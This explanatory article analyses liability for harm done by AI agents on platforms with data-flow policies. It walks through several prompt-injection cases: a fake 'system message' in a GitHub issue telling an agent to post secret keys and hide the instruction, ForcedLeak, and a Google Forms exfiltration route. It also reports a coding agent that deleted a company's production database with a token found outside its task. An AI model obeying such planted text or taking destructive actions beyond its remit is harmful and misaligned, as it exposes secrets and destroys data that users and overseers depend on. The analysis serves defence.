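# Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm despite an advertised data-flow policy

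## What an enforced data-flow policy is and who the parties are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are programs that let it read files, search databases, send messages or run code. An organisation that connects an agent to its email or source code gives the model access to confidential material and, often in the same session, to text written by strangers. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, both offer platforms that they promise will control what agents do with this access through a declared policy. The policy is a set of rules about where data may go or what the agent may do, and ordinary program code enforces it regardless of what the model produces. Agents on such platforms can still leak data or do damage, and who is legally required to bear the loss depends partly on what the policy covered and who was in charge of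 each part of it.

### Agents, sinks and prompt injection

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how an agent usually works as a loop between an application and a model. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, such as `read_file` with a file name. The application, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Because the application can refuse to run a tool, a policy can be enforced by program code that inspects each requested call before the tool runs and allows or blocks it.

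Some of an agent's tools only fetch data. Others, which engineers call sinks, send data out of the agent or change something, for example by posting a comment, paying a bill or overwriting a file. Most of the harm an agent can do involves a sink.

In a prompt injection attack on this arrangement, the attacker writes instructions into material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared document. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the emails as one stretch of text. It has no dependable way to separate the user's instruction from the attacker's, so it may request the forwarding as though the user had asked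 for it.

Developers have several ways to make this less likely. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, list training models to resist planted instructions, putting warnings in each agent's standing instructions, and using classifiers to look for suspicious text. All of these lower the success rate of attacks, but none prevents every attack. Many products therefore also ask a person to approve each risky step, but people who get many approval requests tire of them and stop looking closely.

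### How information-flow control works

Under information-flow control, the model's judgement plays no part in deciding whether a tool call is allowed. The idea is much older than language models, and the labels Costa and colleagues use go back to computer-security research of the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, describes three steps: labelling the data, carrying the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checking them before each tool call.

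Every piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label records how trustworthy the data is, and in the simplest scheme it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label records who may see the data, either as a level (such as "public" or "private") or as a list of permitted readers.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label among its ingredients. A text that draws on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. A text that draws on a public and a private source is private. With lists of readers the rule becomes set intersection, since anyone who reads the combined text may learn something from each ingredient. Suppose that A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both may then go only to the people who appear on both lists:

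{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

This step is crude with language models because nobody can say precisely which parts of a long conversation shaped a given output. The software therefore assumes that all of them did, so a single untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including work unrelated to the email. Costa and colleagues ran a plain agent on a set of simulated office tasks and found that it completed 75% of them without policy checks and 37% with them. Their own design keeps untrusted text out of the main conversation where it can, and its completion rate fell only from 63.5% to 59%. Deployers, the organisations that set up and use agents, thus have a practical reason to loosen a strict policy.

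The check before a tool call applies one or both of two rules, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action" and "permitted flow". The trusted-action rule allows a call that has real consequences only if the decision to make it, and any argument that matters, came from trusted data. The permitted-flow rule allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

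Microsoft gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet authorized to see them, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, any reply it drafts can be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco is not in that set, so the software does not let the agent send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the set would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent it. The calculation that blocks data theft also blocks accidental disclosures like this one, where there is no attacker.

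Costa and colleagues point out that prompt injection remains possible on a platform that applies only the permitted-flow rule. A planted instruction can still cause the agent to send a message, and the rule ensures only that the message contains information its recipients are allowed to see.

### What FIDES and AgentCore Policy check

Microsoft's product, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), implements the research of Costa and colleagues in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), describes FIDES as experimental. According to Microsoft's documentation, it works only for agents written in Python, with a version for .NET, Microsoft's development platform, to follow.

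FIDES labels data by integrity, which is trusted or untrusted, and by confidentiality, which is public, private or "user identity" (for things like personal details and credentials). Whoever writes a tool that fetches data attaches labels to what the tool returns. Whoever writes a sink tool can block it from running once the model has read untrusted data, and can separately cap the confidentiality of the data it may handle. FIDES keeps a running label for the whole conversation, which combines the most restrictive labels of everything the model has read so far. Before each tool call, it compares that label with the tool's settings.

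When the two conflict, FIDES blocks the call by default. The deployer can instead have it ask a person for approval, or let every call through while still tracking the labels, a mode meant for trying out a configuration. Another option, also on by default, replaces untrusted text in the main conversation with a reference number. A second model, which has no tools, reads or summarises the text when needed, so the planted instruction never reaches the model that requests tool calls.

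AWS's product, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, builds on access control, the older practice of deciding who may do what. AWS made it generally available on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent's requests to use tools pass through a checkpoint called the AgentCore Gateway, which checks each one against the deployer's rules. According to the product's documentation, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a basic rule can test who is making the request, which tool and resource it concerns, and what inputs it contains. A request passes only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The rules are in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. Deployers can instead describe a rule in plain English, and the service turns the description into draft rules and tests them for faults such as being too permissive.

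Since the summer, AgentCore rules have been able to depend on more than the current request. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS's new language, Dogwood, adds conditions about earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a share sale only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. Another type of condition tests a score from an outside service, such as an estimate of how likely a text is to contain an attack. The rule applies the score consistently, but the score remains an estimate.

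These are different kinds of check, although both companies describe theirs as deterministic (advertising and contract law determine what that word commits them to). In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. A Cedar rule can allow an agent to read private files and post comments, and it can check each comment's text and destination, but it has no record of where the text came from. A deployer could close much of this gap with a Dogwood rule that forbids comments in any session where the agent has read a file within the past 24 hours, the longest period a condition can cover. But that rule relies on a log of events, which starts empty whenever the calling program opens a new session. It would also treat a harmless file and a file of passwords alike unless the deployer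 added conditions to tell them apart. FIDES tells them apart by the labels on the data, so it depends on somebody having labelled the data correctly.

### An agent that answers bug reports

Microsoft explains FIDES with the example of an agent that looks after a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can report a problem with the software by filing an issue. The agent reads the issues, sorts them and replies. It has four tools: `read_issue`, `read_file`, `write_file` and `post_comment`. It can read private files and post comments that anyone can see.

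An attacker files an issue that looks like a routine complaint about the software failing to build on a Mac. The last paragraph poses as an official system message. It says that the user is a maintainer who has authorised access to the project's secrets. It then tells the agent to read `.env`, a file where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, post the contents as a reply, and not mention the instruction.

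In Microsoft's configuration, FIDES labels issues in public projects as untrusted and public, and file contents as trusted and private. The tool for posting comments may handle only public data, and the tool for writing files may not run once untrusted data has entered the agent's context. Microsoft also turns off the option that hides untrusted text, so that the main model reads the full attack.

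1. The agent calls `read_issue`. The complaint and the planted paragraph arrive together, and the running label becomes untrusted and public.
2. The model follows the planted instruction and requests `read_file` for `.env`. FIDES allows this, since nothing has left the agent yet. The result is private, so the running label becomes untrusted and private.
3. The model requests `post_comment` with the passwords in the text. The conversation is now private and the tool accepts only public data, so FIDES stops the call before it runs.
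4. Because Microsoft has chosen the approval setting for this example, the user receives a request that names the tool and the label that caused the block, and can refuse it or override it.

If the planted paragraph had contained an instruction to overwrite one of the project's files, the ban on untrusted data would also have stopped `write_file`. Microsoft adds that researchers had already shown that an issue in a public project could lead a coding assistant to copy material from a private project into a public comment.

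The method's strength is that the passwords stayed where they were even though the model failed completely. But the protection is narrow. The policy blocked the comment because it contained private data, not because an attacker had prompted it. A false or insulting comment made up entirely of public material would have been within the confidentiality limit.

### What the guarantee depends on

Kolluri and colleagues write that information-flow control rules out prompt injection when the data has appropriate labels and someone has specified the policy correctly. The enforcement code does not ensure either condition. If the developer of `read_file` had labelled its results public, FIDES would have made the same comparison, found no conflict and published the passwords. If a tool's developer supplies no label, a default applies. Microsoft's launch post describes that default as trusted and public,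 while its documentation describes it as untrusted and public.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, pairing 97 ordinary tasks with 36 attacks. They counted 152 successful injections against the plain agent without policy checks, and none against any of the designs they tried with the checks on. But they had labelled as untrusted every type of data that any attack in the collection used, so the labels fitted the attacks from the start. They also excluded some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including messages that the policy permitted and texts that an attacker had altered without changing what the agent did. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it does not show how often a busy deployer gets them right.

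A guarantee also holds only against a threat model, which states who might attack, by what route, and which parts of the system are assumed to be sound. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the main model and the tools' code are trustworthy, and that only the data may be hostile. Some information can escape even when these assumptions hold. An outsider who can observe which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule strict enough to prevent it would make agents nearly useless. They also note that models make mistakes even when all the data is trustworthy, and that these mistakes can be just as harmful. AgentCore's protection covers only the requests that pass through the Gateway.

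An attack on Agent Framework itself in November 2026 is an example of harm from outside the threat model. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, reported that on 17 November someone had uploaded two versions of the Python package without authorisation, both with code that steals credentials. The code ran as soon as Python started and targeted access keys for GitHub and for Microsoft's cloud services, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. A policy that checks an agent's tool calls cannot stop code that runs before the agent has made any, so an organisation that had chosen the framework for its security features could have lost its keys that week even if every label was correct. Microsoft took the project's public repository offline as a precaution, and on 25 November it had no date for restoring it.

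### The parties

Responsibility for the bug-report agent is spread over several companies and people, each with control over a different part.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Platform developer | Microsoft, which makes and markets Agent Framework | The enforcement code, the default settings, the documentation |
| Model provider | The company that supplies the language model | How the model responds to tasks and to planted instructions |
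| Deployer | The organisation that runs the software project | The choice of tools, their labels and limits, and whether a conflict leads to a block or a request for approval |
| User | The maintainer who gives the agent its tasks | The instructions, and the answers to approval requests |
| Injured third party | A customer whose records the stolen password opens | None of the above |

One company or person may fill more than one of these roles. A platform developer may also supply the model, and in a small project the deployer and the user may be the same volunteer. The work can also be split among more parties than the table suggests. With Microsoft's help, GitHub has added automatic labelling of issues and files to the software that connects agents to its site. A deployer who relies on those labels depends on GitHub's judgement, for instance that files in a private project are trustworthy.

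Microsoft describes the security of agents as a "shared responsibility". According to its documentation, Agent Framework provides the building blocks, and the developers of each application are responsible for validating inputs, securing the flow of data and configuring the tools. This is the platform developer's own account of its responsibilities, and a court or regulator may divide them differently.

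The attacker who wrote the false bug report is also responsible, but may be impossible to identify or unable to pay, in which case the injured customer will seek compensation from the other parties. The customer may have a contract with the organisation that ran the agent, but will usually have none with Microsoft or the model provider, and no reason to have heard of the policy that was supposed to protect their records.

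## Four ways harm gets past the policy

Harm can get past the declared policy in four ways. If the bug-report agent leaks a customer's records, who could have prevented the leak depends on which of the four occurred.

| Type of failure | What happened | In the bug-report agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fault | The settings were right, but the platform did not apply them | FIDES lets the passwords out although `read_file` labels them private and `post_comment` accepts only public data |
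| Misconfiguration | The platform applied the settings, but a label, permission or default was wrong | Nobody labelled the output of `read_file`, so FIDES treats the passwords as public |
| Declassification | Someone deliberately released protected data to a destination the policy would otherwise refuse | The maintainer approves the blocked comment |
| Permitted harmful action | The action broke no rule of the policy, but the model made a bad decision | The agent publicly advises users to run a command that deletes their files |

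An investigator can tell these apart by starting from the settings and labels in force when the agent acted. If a person overrode a refusal, the failure is a declassification. If nobody did, and properly working code would have refused the action, the platform has an enforcement fault. If properly working code would have allowed the action, the failure is a misconfiguration when the settings didn't suit the data, and a permitted harmful action otherwise. One incident can combine several of these.

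The investigator needs a record of the agent's calls, and FIDES keeps an audit log by default. Microsoft's documentation describes the log in one place as holding the labels and policy decision for each call, but the table of settings describes it as covering only the calls that FIDES blocked or sent for approval. If the table is correct, the log would have no entry for a comment that FIDES allowed because the check found no conflict.

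### Enforcement faults

In the bug-report agent, an enforcement fault would be an error in FIDES's own code that skips the comparison of labels, so the passwords appear under the attacker's issue. Every setting would be exactly as Microsoft wrote it, so the deployer would find nothing to correct in its configuration.

Companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat were in this position in early 2026. Copilot Chat answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. Administrators can keep it away from sensitive material by combining sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", with data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which restrict what software may do with labelled items. Microsoft (2025) told customers in June 2025 that these rules would soon stop Copilot from processing labelled emails.

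On 21 January 2026 customers began to report that Copilot was summarising confidential emails anyway, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft opened an advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. It found the cause and started to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, but the fix took more than two weeks to spread. A week after opening the advisory, Microsoft moved the incident's start date back to 21 January, without making clear whether the fault began that day or customers first complained then. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected environments, TechInformed reported.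 Public copies of the advisory did not include the number of affected customers or emails.

Microsoft told reporters that Copilot could return content from confidential emails that the user had written. Both The Stack and ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quoted its statement that nobody had gained "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft added that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". That may be true of the customers' settings and of who could open which mailbox. But the rule was meant to keep labelled mail out of Copilot's processing no matter who was asking, and it did not work for those two folders. The Stack had also asked whether sensitive information crossed boundaries inside organisations, and Microsoft did not answer.

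After the fix arrived, Office 365 for IT Pros tested it by sending a message about an invented "Project Bunny" under the Confidential label and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. A rule of the same type now produced the right result, as one would expect if the fault lay in Microsoft's code and not in customers' settings. Microsoft called the fix a "configuration update", but it made the update and deployed it worldwide itself, so the configuration at fault was Microsoft's own and customers could not see it.

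Enforcement can also fail because the software doesn't record everything the agent has read. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Flowsh, an experimental shell (the program through which an agent runs text commands) with information-flow control. A single command can open thousands of files, and Flowsh records each one so that it can combine their labels. If the records arrive faster than Flowsh can process them, some may be lost, and the combined label could then fail to reflect a private file. Flowsh therefore pauses the command when its store of records is three-quarters full. If it still loses records, it assumes that the command may have read every file, so the error leads to an unnecessary refusal rather than a leak.

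### Misconfiguration

The bug-report agent also leaks its passwords if FIDES's code works but the developer of `read_file` forgot to label the output. FIDES then labels the output public by default, and either trusted, according to Microsoft's launch post, or untrusted, according to its documentation. In the post, Microsoft asked developers whether the stricter, untrusted default would suit them. In the documentation, it writes that with this default a tool someone forgot to label "fails closed rather than open", meaning that the mistake leads to a refusal rather than permission.

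The stricter default fails closed for integrity. Suppose the deployer gives the agent a tool for fetching web pages but forgets to label it, and a page contains an instruction to overwrite one of the project's files. FIDES lets `write_file` run if it treats the page as trusted, but blocks it under the stricter default, which treats the page as untrusted. The change makes no difference for confidentiality, because both versions assign "public", the most permissive label available.

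| Forgotten label | What the attacker wants | Default: trusted and public | Default: untrusted and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a tool that fetches web pages | Overwrite a project file | Allowed | Refused |
| On `read_file` | Publish the passwords in a comment | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second row, the attacker's issue has already made the conversation untrusted when the agent opens the password file, so the choice between trusted and untrusted no longer matters. The file's contents are treated as public. Microsoft's code restricts `post_comment` only by capping it at public data, and the conversation is within that cap.

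According to Microsoft's launch post, FIDES also refuses to call `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope. The setting for this is `accepts_untrusted=False`, but in the code that Microsoft prints, only `write_file` has it. With the same setting on `post_comment`, FIDES would have stopped the leak despite the forgotten label. It would also have stopped every reply that the agent tried to write after reading an issue, which is the agent's main job. The documentation mentions a separate list of tools that may run on untrusted data. Leaving a tool off that list does not seem to block it, since `read_file` is not on the list and still runs after the malicious issue arrives in Microsoft's own walkthrough.

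A more workable remedy is to set `default_confidentiality` to private. The output of a forgotten tool would then block public comments until someone added the right label or approved the release. Kim and colleagues give a similar setting as an example for Flowsh, in which a file without a label counts as untrusted and only the user may read it. FIDES lets the deployer choose this but does not start from it. (Whether a permissive default makes a product legally defective is a question for product liability law.)

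Deployers can open the same gap in other ways while the platform works as configured. They can raise the cap on `post_comment` to private because the refusals have become a nuisance, or leave FIDES in its trial mode, which blocks nothing, after the trial ends.

Sometimes the wrong setting is the platform vendor's. In 2025 the security company Noma found an attack, now known as ForcedLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer and sales records. The attacker submits a sales enquiry through a company's web form, with instructions hidden in the text. When an employee later asks the agent about the enquiry, the agent also follows the hidden instructions. It looks up sensitive sales information and sends it to the attacker's web domain in the form of an image (The Hacker News, 2025).

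Salesforce controlled that last step with a list of approved domains, but the registration for one of them, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, an attacker could buy it cheaply. The new owner would then receive the data at an address Salesforce had approved. Noma called this "a trusted exfiltration channel", as quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce.

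ForcedLeak counts as a misconfiguration by the platform developer rather than an enforcement fault. Noma described the attack as a bypass of the control, but the attack sent data to a domain on the list, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the code misread the list. A deployer could have set up its own agent carefully and still lost its data. The same could happen with the bug-report agent if its deployer relied on GitHub's automatic labels and GitHub had labelled a private file as public.

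Salesforce has since recovered the domain. From 8 September 2025, its agents could use only external addresses on a trusted list, and each customer's administrators had to add the ones their agents needed, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. If one of those domains expires, the deployer will have made the same mistake that Salesforce did.

An administrator can also create a leak by approving a valid domain. In January 2026 Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, described an attack on the email application Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores whatever data a request contains, so an attacker could collect the contents of a victim's inbox in their own form. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives the same address as its example of one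 an administrator might add. The example shows how reasonable such an entry looks to an administrator, though it does not mean that Agentforce Coworker has Superhuman's weakness.

### Declassification

Some releases of private data are legitimate. Suppose a real user reports that the software will not build, and the maintainer asks the agent to reply with the compiler version, which is recorded in a private settings file. Once the agent has read the file, the conversation is labelled private and FIDES blocks the comment, because it cannot detect that the comment contains only a harmless version number. If the deployer has switched on `approval_on_violation`, the maintainer gets an approval request instead of the block, agrees, and the comment is posted. The label and the rule were both correct, but a person made an exception. If the maintainer also approves a comment that contains the passwords,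 the harm comes from a declassification.

Microsoft recommends outright blocking for live agents in "low-trust" environments, and approval requests for interactive use, development and testing. Its bug-report example uses approval requests even though the agent reads text from anyone on the internet. A deployer who copies the example will also be using approval requests instead of blocking.

Deployers could prevent careless approvals by allowing no approvals, but then the agent would often be unable to finish its work. Under information-flow control, labels normally only become stricter, which researchers call label creep. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and reads a private file on the fifth, that call and the 15 after it all count as private, even if only one of them used anything from the file.

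Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce the problem. Their study used a simulation without any language models. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls depended on the results of others, and divided the calls among five agents. They marked between 4 and 20 of the calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data stayed sensitive for the rest of the task, and nothing in the simulation could remove a label. For each arrangement, they measured

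utility loss = (calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received it) ÷ (all calls)

and compared it with an ideal arrangement, in which two agents had a direct connection only if the task required one. With four sensitive calls, the loss was about 5 percentage points above the ideal when all messages went through a central coordinator, 4 points above it in a hierarchy with managers, and 3 points above it in a ring. Connecting every agent to every other did as well as the ideal, since no data had to pass through an agent that did not need it.

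Using more agents reduced the loss further, and so did giving the sensitive calls to a few specialised agents. But more agents need more connections, and someone has to monitor each one. If every agent is connected to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. No arrangement eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need ways to declassify data.

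Part of this result comes from the way losses were counted. A sensitive call counts as a loss even when it affects nothing else, so a task with four sensitive calls out of 20 can never score below 20%. The simulation also leaves out methods such as FIDES's option of keeping untrusted text away from the main model. The conclusion is still sound, because the maintainer wants a public reply that contains a fact from a private file, and no arrangement of agents can turn that fact into public data without somebody deciding to release it.

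Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office-type tasks, running each three times with an agent using OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Sol. The agent completed 88.2% of the runs when an approver was available, but only 58.8% when nobody was available and Flowsh blocked whatever it could not show to be safe. The whole difference came from tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data, where completion fell from 21 of 27 runs to 6. The bug-report agent does this type of work, since it reads strangers' reports alongside private files.

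People therefore have to approve some releases, and they may not do so carefully. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve roughly 93% of its permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate, according to Anthropic figures cited by Kim and colleagues. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests may well be harmless. It also covers all permission requests, not only those to release private data. The decline in attention is more worrying, because an attack may come after dozens of routine requests.

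One response is to ask for approval less often. Flowsh runs a command in isolation, observes which files and websites it uses, and asks only if the result would break a rule. Kim and colleagues compared it with a "lax" sandbox, a closed-off environment that allows every operation but cannot guarantee that any is safe. In this comparison, the sandbox had to request approval for every action whose safety it could not guarantee. They ran the comparison on the office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a public collection of 89 tasks for agents that work through a shell.

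| | Lax sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks: approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks: completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Terminal-Bench: approvals per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench: completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |

Flowsh reduced approvals by a factor of 5.8 on the office tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, but lowered the task completion rate by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points. Some of that drop is due to the prototype rather than the method. In 21 of the 267 Terminal-Bench runs, for instance, the agent failed because it needed a program to keep running in the background, and Flowsh shuts down everything a command started when the command ends.

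Counting approvals also understates Flowsh's benefit during an attack. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the user would not already have approved a series of harmless requests. But the tests used a simulated approver that refused every malicious action and accepted every other one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet verified whether Flowsh's requests help real people make better decisions.

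Another response is to limit which releases can happen without approval. Robust declassification allows private data to go to someone not on its list of readers only if an attacker cannot have influenced the release. Kim and colleagues achieve this by joining the two rules from information-flow control with "or", so that data may leave if everything that shaped the decision was trusted or if every recipient is permitted to read it. Suppose the maintainer starts a new session and tells the agent to publish a paragraph from a private design document. The agent has read nothing from outside, so the release goes ahead without approval. If the agent has already read a stranger's issue, the same release needs approval, because the issue could have prompted it.

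When the maintainer approves the attacker's comment, the release is not robust in this sense. A trusted person made the final decision, but the attacker chose what that person saw. Robust declassification also doesn't protect against a model's own mistakes. If the agent misunderstands a genuine instruction and publishes the wrong private document, the rule allows the release because everything that influenced the agent was trusted. Deployers who want to catch such errors can remove the exception, but they will get more requests for approval.

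### Permitted harmful actions

A data-flow policy limits where data goes and what untrusted text can cause, but an agent can still do a lot of damage within those limits. Suppose the bug-report agent reads an honest complaint about a failed build and tells the user to delete a certain folder, which turns out to contain the user's work. The complaint and the advice are both public, and `post_comment` may handle public data. Every label is correct, and nobody has overridden anything. A stricter setting might have prevented the comment, but only by preventing the agent from giving any advice.

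The best-known recent case of a destructive decision by an agent happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident two days later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

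To do so it needed an access token, a string of characters that proves to Railway that a request comes from an authorised customer. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The deletion also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, so the company had to use a copy that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

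When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the instructions it had violated, including never to guess and never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane presents the reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The reply is better evidence of what instructions the agent had, and Crane confirms that they match Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. As the agent quoted it, the instruction about destructive commands mentioned only commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it did not literally cover deleting a database, though the deletion was clearly against its spirit.

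More important for the classification, the model read these instructions as text, and no code enforced them. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Code did enforce Railway's rule, which required only a valid token. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that the request was properly authenticated and Railway's system treated it like any other. Judged by the enforced rule, the deletion was a permitted harmful action.

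A misconfiguration also contributed, because the token could do far more than its purpose required. The two companies disagree about whose mistake that was. Crane says Railway did not offer tokens with narrower powers and gave no warning about the broad ones. Railway's Abdelwahab says it did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but that the process of creating a token did not make it obvious which to choose.

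An enforcement fault is also possible. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions capable of destroying production environments. If PocketOS had such a guardrail switched on and it did not work, Cursor's code failed to apply its own policy. If the guardrail was only another instruction to the model, or was never switched on, no enforcement was in place. Crane's account does not establish which of these happened.

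Abdelwahab reported that Railway had since recovered all the data. Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions through its website to deletions by program. Its documentation had previously described such deletions as permanent, as a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, after another customer lost a volume on 13 April.

Information-flow control might not have saved the database. No attacker was involved, and if PocketOS had labelled its own project files as trusted, the decision to delete would have come entirely from trusted data. The token went to Railway, which was entitled to receive it, so the request would have satisfied both of the usual rules. Under Flowsh's stricter example settings, which treat an unlabelled file as untrusted and private, the request would have needed approval. But approving a network request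 in Flowsh means allowing data of a certain sensitivity to go to a certain address. PocketOS had good reason to let its software communicate with Railway, and a user might easily have approved the request without noticing that it would delete a database.

### Borderline cases

Approval requests of that kind are hard to classify. Microsoft lists among FIDES's limitations that "approvals are coarse". Suppose the application shows the maintainer only that `post_comment` wants to run in a private conversation. The maintainer has just asked for the compiler version from a private file and assumes that the request is about that. In fact the comment contains the passwords. FIDES applied its settings, so this is not an enforcement fault, and the labels were right. The maintainer did override a refusal, which makes it a declassification in form. But a release is hardly deliberate if the person making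 it cannot see what is being released, and the company that designed the request had more control over that than the person who answered it. (How far approval should shift the blame to the user is disputed.)

A platform can make approvals more specific. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a person's permission to release sensitive data applies to one exact message, one recipient and particular versions of the source files. Sending the message uses up the permission, and the sources keep their labels. Approval to publish the compiler version would then not allow the passwords to be published, because the content would be different. The system also treats trustworthiness separately, so permission to release a text does not make the text any more reliable. Approvals this specific make clear afterwards exactly what the maintainer agreed to, though they do not guarantee that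 the maintainer will read the message before agreeing.

Exceptions can also become settings. A maintainer who is tired of approving harmless comments may raise the cap on `post_comment` so that it accepts private data from then on. Approving one comment is a declassification, because the rule still applies to the next one. Raising the cap changes the rule, so if a comment later exposes passwords, the failure is a misconfiguration, even though someone made the change on purpose. This difference affects who is likely to be responsible, because the user usually answers approval requests, while the deployer controls the settings.

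Sometimes a model decides what to release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, in which ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share data. Where necessary, the code calls a separate model to compare the proposed text with the protected records. That model cannot see the agent's conversation, so it is harder to manipulate. In the paper's tests, between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items leaked, depending on the attack. When an item leaks because the separate model misjudged it, the code has run the check as designed and no person has chosen to release the item. This failure resembles a permitted harmful action more than a maintainer's approval, because the policy itself left the decision to a model.

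The classification also depends on whether the code or Microsoft's description of it defines the policy. If the code does, a deployer who copies the bug-report example from Microsoft's post and forgets to label `read_file` has made a configuration error. But Microsoft also wrote in the same post that FIDES refuses to call `post_comment` while untrusted content is in scope. A deployer could expect a refusal based on that description, so the failure to refuse looks much more like an enforcement fault.

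## What advertised guarantees and contract terms commit each party to

A platform developer that advertises a declared policy makes a promise about what its software will do, but its terms of use usually withdraw part of that promise. Whether anyone can recover money for the bug-report agent's leak depends on how much of the promise remains and who is entitled to rely on it. Most decisions on this question come from the United States, where AWS and Microsoft are based.

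### Deception, warranty and misrepresentation

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone relied on the claim. If the company addresses a particular audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim. A company can therefore assume more knowledge when it addresses programmers than when it addresses the general public.

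Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a deployer or an injured customer cannot sue under it. Most states have similar consumer protection laws, and many of those allow private lawsuits.

A buyer can sue a seller for breaching an express warranty even if the seller was not careless. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every state, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty", but mere praise does not count. Courts disagree about how far this rule covers software, and they are less likely to apply it to a cloud service such as AgentCore. The deployer of a cloud service would therefore normally have to rely on the promises in the contract.

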